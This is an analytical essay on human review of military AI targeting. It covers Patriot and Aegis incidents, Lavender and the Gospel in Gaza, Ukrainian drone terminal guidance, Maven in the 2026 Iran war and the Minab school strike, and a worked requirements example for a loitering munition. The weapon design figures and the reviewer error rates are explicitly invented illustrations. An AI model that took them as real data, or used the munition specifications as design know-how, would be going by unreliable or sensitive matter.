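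US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, as the military's news service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The finding cleared the crew, but it should worry anyone who relies on human approval, because people can follow every rule and still act on a machine's mistake.

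Commanders responded by adding a safeguard, but it failed too. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes what happened. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. In April, electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready".

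The director only wanted them to prepare. But in automatic mode, a launcher fires at the track as soon as it is ready, and one launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the missile's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18, and the pilot was killed. Hawley thinks the launch crew did not know for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a low rate of misidentification was dangerous. The board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also called the system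 a "substantial success" because Patriots appear to have shot down all nine missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

More human involvement would not have been enough without better preparation. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Investigators criticised the training as "rote drills" that gave crews little practice in judgment. Crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

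Hawley had warned the army about this in a 1992 paper. But after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army shortened the training and gave the work to less experienced crews. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. After 2003 the army began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, and crews made similar mistakes in tests when events didn't follow the script.

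### The Navy's practice with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system offers a useful comparison because its automatic functions are much like Patriot's. Both can identify radar tracks and fire by themselves, but the two services used these functions differently:

| | Patriot (Army, up to 2003) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Sailors make the main decisions |
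| Identification | Crews tended to accept the system's classification | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even in automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills, with emphasis on speed | Warns that identification equipment may fail |
| Well-known failure | Crews acted on wrong classifications | A crew overrode correct information |

In the Navy's deadlier failure, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had intelligence warnings of an attack, and knew of the attack on the USS Stark a year earlier.

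The comparison shows that scepticism towards the machine is not enough, because the Vincennes crew had a correct reading available and replaced it with what they feared. Several people were involved in the identification, but they shared that fear. The comparison doesn't show which service had the better policy, because Patriot crews in 2003 had many allied aircraft flying overhead and a handful of accidents is too few for comparing error rates.

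### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the correct nominations, so she stops 30 errors and loses 45 correct targets. Of the 925 nominations she approves, 70 are wrong. Her review has lowered the error rate from 10 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

Without any review, 10 per cent would have been wrong. The review has therefore removed fewer than a third of the errors, and a human has signed off on each of the 70 that remain. A commander who hears that an officer approved each target could easily think the list is much more accurate than it is.

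How many errors a reviewer catches depends on how long she has and what she can see. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from bad data, such as a phone number attached to the wrong man, and look normal on her screen. She could spot the other 40, such as a bus that the software has labelled as a troop carrier. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Review of each nomination | Errors caught | Correct nominations rejected | Errors left among approvals | Reviewer hours for all 1,000 |
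|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0 |
| 20 seconds, same screen | 10 | 18 | 90 of 972 (9.3%) | about 6 |
| 5 minutes, same screen | 30 | 45 | 70 of 925 (7.6%) | about 83 |
| 30 minutes, same screen | 40 | 45 | 60 of 915 (6.6%) | 500 |
| 30 minutes, with a separate source | 75 | 45 | 25 of 880 (2.8%) | 500 |

A 20-second review, the length some Israeli officers reportedly described in Gaza, hardly changes the list. Extending the review from five minutes to thirty takes six times as many hours and catches only ten more errors, because by then the reviewer has found everything she can from her screen. The half hour is far more useful if she can also consult information the software did not use, such as a recent report from someone who knows the man.

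For the same reason, a second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If two people each catch 30 per cent of the errors independently, 49 errors remain among about 861 approvals, or 5.7 per cent, and the reviewers wrongly reject about 88 good targets. If both look at the same screen and overlook the same things, all 70 errors missed by the first reviewer remain.

A more accurate machine would be worth having even if it made the reviewer complacent. If only 50 nominations were wrong and she caught 10 per cent of them, 45 errors would remain, fewer than the 70 in the first example. But she would stop only five errors while rejecting about 48 good targets, and the army would have to ask what purpose her review served.

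### What helps a reviewer

The reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the machine. In 1983 Petrov could compare the satellite warning with ground radar, but the Patriot crew got both the Tornado's flight path and its lack of an identification signal from the system that had misjudged them. An army can also ask the reviewer to record her own identification before she sees the software's, as the aircraft experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. These checks take time, so they suit planned strikes better than missile defence.

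A forced delay, in which the system blocks approval for a set period, gives the reviewer time but nothing to do with it. Neither aircraft experiment tested a forced delay. The standby rule in Iraq was a kind of delay, and it failed because the tactical director forgot or did not know what "ready" would trigger. Delay can also leave people undefended. After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from the fighting, though luckily no more missiles came.

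Time and contrary evidence are not enough if nobody with authority will listen. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches because its faulty accounting software showed money missing. The case involved no AI and no battlefield deadline, but managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty. A junior officer who doubts a target is in a similar position to those branch operators if she has to prove the machine wrong before she may refuse. She needs to be able to withhold approval because the evidence is too weak, without having to identify the error.

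Reviewers who are shown the machine's confidence may follow it when they shouldn't. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, which it would be if the description were accurate, but the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right. A score of 97 per cent helps a reviewer only if the software has been right about 97 per cent of the time in similar conditions, and a score calculated from criteria as broad as Patriot's could be high and wrong.

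The evidence for training is stronger, though indirect. Hawley recommends long, hands-on practice with difficult cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to look harder. A slide presentation on automation bias, by contrast, might only move people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, the level at which Horowitz and Kahn found that people relied on AI most.

Reviewers also need to learn about their mistakes, which they seldom do when a strike destroys the evidence. Airport security offers a partial solution, in which X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons among the real bags and screeners learn afterwards whether they caught them. A military headquarters could plant known errors among its nominations in the same way, if it removed them before anyone could act on them. It could then measure the two rates that were invented for the example above, and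 see whether they got worse late in a shift or when the pace increased. Planted errors would be less useful for faults in the underlying data, because staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

Reviewers cannot make up for every earlier decision. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that poor contact between software developers and military users was an underlying cause of both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot accidents. The Tornado case supports his argument, since the overbroad missile criteria were in the computer before the crew started work. The campaign group ARI goes further, claiming in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and wants the military to certify systems before buying them. ARI's claim is a good reason to test the human check before signing a contract,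 but it is too strong. The Army and the Navy gave their crews very different roles in systems with similar automatic functions, and an armed force can still change its staffing, training and rules for refusal after buying a system.

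## AI targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces rarely publish how their staff check targets in wartime, so most of what outsiders know about these checks in recent wars comes from anonymous officers and official denials. The technology also differed between the wars. In Gaza, Israel used software that proposed people and buildings as targets. In Ukraine, drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. In Iran, the United States used a targeting system that contained a commercial language model.

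### The Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other structures for Israeli forces to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that in the May 2021 Gaza operation "the machine" produced 100 targets in a day, where the military had previously produced 50 a year. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that these figures show how fast the military nominated targets, not how often it struck them. Between the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and mid-December, Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military said AI helped it select many of them and reduced civilian casualties.

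In *‘Lavender’*, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) drew on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers to report that the Lavender system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the first weeks of the war. The army gave sweeping approval to use the lists after staff checked a sample by hand and found about 90 per cent of the identifications correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human".

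Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a study of Lavender in June 2026. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they explain that the software gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group or be close to one. Officers set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target. Lowering the threshold makes the list longer and normally increases the share of mistakes. Choosing this seemingly technical setting therefore means deciding how many innocent people to put at risk.

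Rehak says the system uses "positive-unlabeled learning". Developers give the software examples of known members and a much larger set of people nobody has classified. The software learns which patterns distinguish the known members, then searches for those patterns in everyone else. This method suits an agency that has files on some militants but no list of confirmed civilians. Without such a list, it is hard to measure how often the software flags civilians by mistake. Woodcock and Rehak relied on public sources and had no access to the system.

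The result also depends on whom the developers count as a known member. Fortune (2024) reported that the training data included civil defence workers, but had not itself verified the officers' accounts. If so, the software may have learned to associate a rescue worker's calls and movements with membership of Hamas. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It examined Israeli military publications that describe treating shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone and address, as signs of militancy. Many civilians will show the same signs, because the war has driven most people from their homes. Human Rights Watch could not fully establish which data Lavender used.

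If 10 per cent of 37,000 identifications were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. That figure may understate the problem, because the sample tested whether people had ties to Hamas, not whether Israeli forces could lawfully attack them. Hamas also governed Gaza, so the list could have included ministry clerks who worked for Hamas but took no part in the fighting, and were therefore civilians protected from attack.

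Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which five people could finish in just over a working week. At half an hour each, the checks take 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for a staff of 50. Israel could have found 50 analysts, but it would have had to wait for them to finish checking the list or attack fewer people. The officers' accounts do not establish how many people on the list Israeli forces attacked, or whether every unit worked as fast as the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name.

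### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Its response published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In June 2024, the military said that being in the database does not make someone a lawful target. It also said that analysts must investigate the Gospel's suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval.

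*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts partly compatible. In both, the software processes the data first and a person then approves the target. The accounts differ over what that person did. The military's description of its rules cannot settle this, because the officers were describing how people applied those rules at night with dozens of names waiting. The accounts also conflict directly over whether any system predicts who is a militant. The military says none of its systems does, but a system that scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group is making that prediction.

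*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that nobody can fully verify the claims unless Israel gives outsiders access to its systems. It still judges that the evidence points to a use of AI that favoured speed over accuracy. That judgement seems fair, because six officers with direct experience gave a detailed account and the military has not published any records of its reviews that contradict it. But the officers' figures for error and review time are unaudited testimony.

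Later reporting described software influencing a decision about bystanders. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from a Turkish state broadcaster, relays a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with Israeli soldiers. Before a planned bombing of 50 buildings in northern Gaza, software compared the number of active mobile phones with an estimate of the population. If less than a quarter of the population appeared to be present, the bombing could go ahead. The soldiers said the method did not account for children without phones, phones that were switched off or areas with poor signal.

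Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 200 phones are active. The software would estimate that 20 per cent of the residents remain and allow the attack. If each phone's owner is with one child who has no phone, 400 people, or 40 per cent, remain. An officer who saw only the 20 per cent estimate could review the decision carefully and still get it wrong.

### The casualty limits that people set

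Two of Abraham's sources alleged that early in the war the army permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. Commanders chose that limit, so better software would not have changed it, and it could account for far more deaths than the software's mistakes. If 10 per cent of the names on a target list were wrong, 100 attacks would target about ten wrong people. With a limit of 15, the same attacks could kill up to 1,500 bystanders without breaking the rule. The real number could be much lower, since 15 is a maximum.

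Former Israeli personnel gave the newspaper Haaretz a similar account in October 2026, summarised in Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. They said the military loosened its limits after 7 October and brought reservists with no intelligence background into the targeting directorate. They also said staff there marked people as targets for displaying Hamas symbols on Facebook, which suggests that people can lower the standard of evidence without using an algorithm.

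They also described the attack of 31 October 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander who was in a tunnel beneath the Jabalia refugee camp. Officers didn't know which building he was under, so they chose to bring down several occupied buildings above the tunnel. The military calculated that about 100 people would be killed or wounded. Hamas reported 400 killed or wounded, and one of the veterans said the military later put the deaths at around 250. Unlike a 20-second approval, this decision was made by the chief of staff, the most senior officer, who considered a single named target and knew that many civilians would probably die. A rule requiring human control would not have prevented the attack, although the law on proportionality might have.

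The size of the limits is also disputed. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, a participant says the military approved one attack with an estimate of 500 deaths. According to the Egyptian outlet elbalad.news, a senior Israeli officer told the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that this figure was baseless and that the limits were in the tens. If the testimony about Biari is right, at least one attack exceeded that range. The senior officer also said that an intelligence officer approved each target before a commander decided whether to attack.

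Software still affects the death toll, because each additional target is another attack in which commanders may use the limit. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI also made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. His argument identifies a weakness in how armies apply proportionality. Officers judge each attack separately, so every attack can look acceptable while nobody considers whether the whole campaign is. But his title claims more than the evidence supports, since air forces have destroyed cities without AI, and the available accounts do not show how many fewer people Israel would have killed without it.

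### Drones that lose their link in Ukraine

Software in Ukraine often does a much narrower job. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by live video, which tends to fail near the end of the flight because the target has a jammer or the drone has dropped behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good. The software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if the link to the pilot is lost.

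By that point the pilot has decided that the object is a lawful target, that attacking it is justified and that the drone should go now, but those decisions don't account for anything that happens afterwards. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. If soldiers climb out of the vehicle with their hands up during that time, or an ambulance stops alongside, nobody can call off the attack. The software may also lose the vehicle behind smoke and lock on to a similar one that the pilot never chose.

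A drone that loses its link after a person has marked a target, and then completes the attack on its own, is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Morally, this differs little from ordinary piloting if the drone flies without its link for 20 seconds along an empty road, but the difference is larger if it flies for several minutes through a village. If the drone loses its link before anyone has marked a target and then looks for one itself, it is an autonomous weapon.

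Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and it is old for a war in which both sides change their equipment every few months. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many attacks end with the drone navigating autonomously.

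Software does worse when it has to find the target itself. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, the Ukrainian drone developer Matviyuk calls the error in Iran a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Matviyuk also says, in the copy run by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is consistent with Bondar's figure, because following a tank that a pilot has marked is much easier than noticing one under a net. The Ukrainian companies interviewed for the article said they leave the final decision to strike to a person. They have a commercial reason for this as well as an ethical one, because a drone that misses more than half of the targets is not yet reliable enough to operate alone.

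### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand, so the 86-second average does not show how long they spent on each.

Much of the preparation went through the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is made by the American company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. The Washington Post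 reported that the military also used Maven to generate and prioritise targets.

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier press reports relayed by The Decoder. Anthropic was by then in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The figure is close to the number of targets struck, but the suggested and struck targets may not have been the same. No published account gives the share of Claude's suggestions that officers accepted, or explains whether the model found new targets or ranked ones already on file.

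US Central Command ran the campaign in Iran. Its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while people made the final decisions about what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nobody has produced evidence that a machine launched a strike there without human approval.

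### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. His administration has not formally accepted responsibility.

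Reports on the Minab school strike give different death tolls. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's figures, and *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) gives Bloomberg's count. *Old intelligence and AI?* (Newswav) cites Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, and *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), a republished CNN report on the investigation, cites Iranian state media.

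| Who gives the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| General prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iran's ambassador to the United Nations | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives another total, 165. The prosecutor gave the most detailed count, listing 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child as well as the pupils. State media counted 48 more children than the prosecutor but fewer than half as many adults.

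The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The account below comes from anonymous officials, and much of it comes from a single Bloomberg investigation that other outlets repeated, so their articles add little evidence.

By 2017, satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed a football pitch and children's play markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database. When the war began, Central Command used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

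CNN's sources said that databases used for targeting carried alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were in the software that staff used to develop targets. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", to supply enough targets for the start of the war. Two sources said that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike.

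Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays further findings that the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the site. It also relays that Maven had helped reduce much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target. An honest mistake about a target is not automatically a war crime, but commanders who ignore a warning that their data are old will find it hard to claim that they met this requirement.

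### What AI contributed to the error

Accounts of AI's role in the Iran school strike seem to conflict. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited people familiar with the strike who blamed human error. It noted that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site already on record. That month, The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error in the target list. But officials who later described the Pentagon's findings named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes.

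Both accounts can be true, because the later officials did not claim that software had chosen the school. They said some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. People made the original mistake years earlier, but the staff's trust in Maven may have given them less reason to look for it. The staff treated the absence of a warning from Maven as a check, which is a form of automation bias that the usual experiments don't test.

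Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, but a tool that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if its users think it does something else. The Pentagon could have prevented such a misunderstanding by telling staff plainly which checks Maven performed. None of the published accounts shows that Claude or any other language model proposed the school as a target, reviewed it or summarised the intelligence about it.

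Better automated checks might have helped. Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the matter said they have already found some anomalies. These functions could catch a site like Minab if the evidence against targeting it is in a system they can search. They will be less useful when commanders are willing to bypass alerts.

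### A human in the loop at every step

The record of the Iran war is consistent with the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. People put the Minab site on the list, overrode the alerts and approved the strike. The Israeli military can make the same claim about Lavender, because an officer who spends only 20 seconds on a name has still approved it.

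The statement is therefore true of the cases that worry critics most, and it doesn't show how well the people did their work. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which NDTV describes, contains the warning that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". To show that its staff did think, the Pentagon could publish how long they spent on each target, what evidence they consulted besides Maven and how many nominations they rejected.

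The United States largely created its own time pressure in Iran by choosing the date of its attack and the number of targets for the first day. Commanders could have left every target with an outdated file until the second week. Waiting would have let Iran move some equipment, which is a real military disadvantage, but Iran could not have moved buildings such as the school in Minab.

Preparing more targets also makes old database errors more dangerous. A staff that prepares ten targets a week may never use a particular wrong entry, but one that needs 1,000 for a single day will use much of the database, including entries that nobody has checked for years. Faster analysis does not reduce this risk unless the military also spends more on keeping its records current. That work is slow, and the Pentagon's cuts to civilian-protection staff made it harder.

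### What secrecy hides

None of this shows whether AI made these wars more or less deadly for civilians. That would require error rates for similar strikes planned without AI, and no army has published any. Israel's claim that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties could be right about a given attack. But without the Israeli military's files, outsiders can't compare the attacks the Gospel influenced with the rest, or tell how many people died because Lavender wrongly marked them. In Ukraine, the armies hold whatever evidence survives an attack.

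Secrecy can also keep a military from learning. After a notable American strike, analysts normally complete a third stage of damage assessment, a review of all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that it was delayed because it had to examine failures that went back years. Even so, a plain warning about unconnected databases, without blaming anyone, could have helped officers choosing targets in April.

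The Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon said in October that the investigation was continuing, and the 30 days would not begin while it maintains that position.

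## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

Before the strike on Minab, some American staff expected Maven to identify outdated intelligence, but it did not. A written requirement could have prevented this misunderstanding. For example, it could have said, "Maven shall warn the user if nobody has checked what a building is used for in the past 12 months." An engineer can build this warning, and a tester can load 200 old files and count how many trigger it. The Pentagon's principle that AI must be "reliable" also applied to Maven, but nobody could have worked out this rule from it.

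### What the official words leave open

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, NATO adopted six in 2021, and Britain published five in 2022. In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a set of internal rules for putting its principles into practice. The three lists cover much the same ground:

| Concern | United States | NATO | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
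| Obeying the law | Not a separate principle | Lawfulness | Not a separate principle |
| People answer for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| People understand the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Avoiding unfair results | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| It works as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
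| People can stop it | Governable | Governability | Not a separate principle |
| Effects on people | Not a separate principle | Not a separate principle | Human-centricity |

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 but kept the six principles. Britain has done the most to make specific people responsible for applying AI principles. JSP 936 requires project teams to assess ethical risks and the main parts of the defence organisation to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. These officers now report on their work in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Engineers with concerns can consult them, but the officers still need measurable criteria.

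The American principle that AI must be "governable" requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. To build this, an engineer needs to know who may stop the system, how quickly it must respond, and what it should do if the radio link fails. A drone that takes 30 seconds to obey a stop command can be stopped earlier in its flight, but not during a final dive that lasts ten seconds. The "traceable" principle requires that the relevant staff understand the technology and that others can audit its data and methods, but it does not specify which staff, or how long they must keep records.

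What a principle requires can also change while its name stays the same. In 2020 "responsible" meant that staff exercise judgment and care. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a strategy under which responsible AI also means using models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office.

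The same list of principles covers a spare-parts forecast and a guided missile, so the principles have to be general and the numerical requirements have to be set later for each system. IBM's *Implementing "Responsible AI" Principles in Defence*, a guide from a company that sells AI, recommends a fact sheet for each model listing the person responsible, the data used, the model's performance compared with people's, and the results of audits. The fact sheet is useful only if somebody has decided how well the model must perform.

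### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" has the same weakness. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it still has no agreed definition, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in 2018.

They began with a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for what they do only if their action comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp is not responsible, because he would have done the same if a child had been lying under it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the theory into two conditions for control over a machine:

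- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If an ambulance beside the target is a reason not to attack, its arrival must make a difference to what happens.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person who understands its abilities and likely effects, and who knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

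The "system" here includes operators and procedures. It can therefore satisfy the tracking condition even if the weapon cannot recognise ambulances, as long as an operator can see one and stop the attack.

Having a human in the loop guarantees neither tracking nor tracing. People approved the strike on Minab, but tracking failed because the evidence of a school was in a separate database and did not affect their decision. Tracing failed in Iraq in 2003, when a Patriot director ordered launchers to "ready", apparently without realising that one would fire. A ship's automatic gun firing over empty sea can satisfy both conditions without anyone approving its shots. Liu and Xu want AI to do no more than support human decisions in high-risk tasks, a stricter rule that would deprive the ship of its defence against missiles that arrive in seconds.

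To design for tracking, a team can list every reason for not attacking and write beside each one what would detect it. For a drone that hunts missile launchers, the list might include civilians nearby, a crew trying to surrender, and a commander who has changed her mind. The commander can call off the attack if the radio link works. No sensor reliably detects surrender, so the team must either have an operator watch the video for it or restrict the drone to uses where surrender will not arise. If nothing can detect a reason, the team must limit where, when or against what the army may use the weapon.

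Testers can check tracing too. They could describe 20 situations to a commander, ask her what the weapon will do in each, and compare her answers with its actual behaviour. If she gets only 12 right, she doesn't understand the weapon well enough to be responsible for it, even if she has signed a form saying she is. The American principle of traceability would not require this test, because a system can be well documented without its commander having read the documents.

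Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave others to decide which reasons are relevant, which is difficult because an army and the people living under its drones will not list the same ones. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a theory engineers can apply directly. That is fair, but the two conditions do explain why a signature alone is not control, and they give a design team specific things to look for.

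### A loitering munition, from principle to signature

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition that destroys mobile missile launchers in open farmland. The munition finds a launcher with its own sensors and dives on it, while an operator watches the video and can stop the attack. The figures in this example are invented.

The team starts from the principle that people must be able to stop the system, then looks for a hazard, meaning a way someone could be wrongly killed. The team imagines a school bus driving up to the launcher during the dive.

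To save the children, the operator needs about two seconds to notice the bus and one second to press the button. The signal takes half a second, and the munition takes another second and a half to turn away. That makes five seconds, in which a munition diving at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres. The operator must therefore be able to recognise the bus while the munition is still at least 250 metres away from it.

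At that distance, a camera with a 40-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels across shows a strip about 180 metres wide. A ten-metre bus covers about 35 pixels, which should be enough to recognise it. A person half a metre wide covers fewer than two pixels, so the operator would probably miss a child standing beside the launcher. The team must fit a lens with a narrower field of view, slow the dive, or accept that the abort button does not protect people on foot and keep the munition away from them.

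The team can calculate the time limit in a similar way. If the nearest village is ten kilometres away and cars travel at 60 kilometres an hour, a family could drive into the area ten minutes after the commander last checked the road. The munition should therefore stop searching after ten minutes unless somebody keeps watching the road.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
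| Jamming makes the munition stray | **Area:** attack only targets at least 100 m inside the cleared zone, and never when its position error may exceed 100 m | Fly it with satellite navigation jammed | Its own position log and a separate radar track | Chief engineer |
| Civilians arrive after the commander's check | **Duration:** stop searching after 10 minutes and come down at a chosen empty spot | Let the time run out with the radio link on and off | Logs of all flights, including failures | Chief engineer |
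| A lorry looks like a launcher | **Target class:** one type of launcher, with wrongful attacks on fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles examined | Fly the sensors past lorries, tractors and buses in varied weather | Recordings, correct labels and every error | Head of an independent test team |
| Something changes during the dive | **Abort time:** turn away within 5 seconds of a visible change, or at once if the link fails | Surprise operators with a bus during practice dives | The time each operator and each component took | Head of the same test team |

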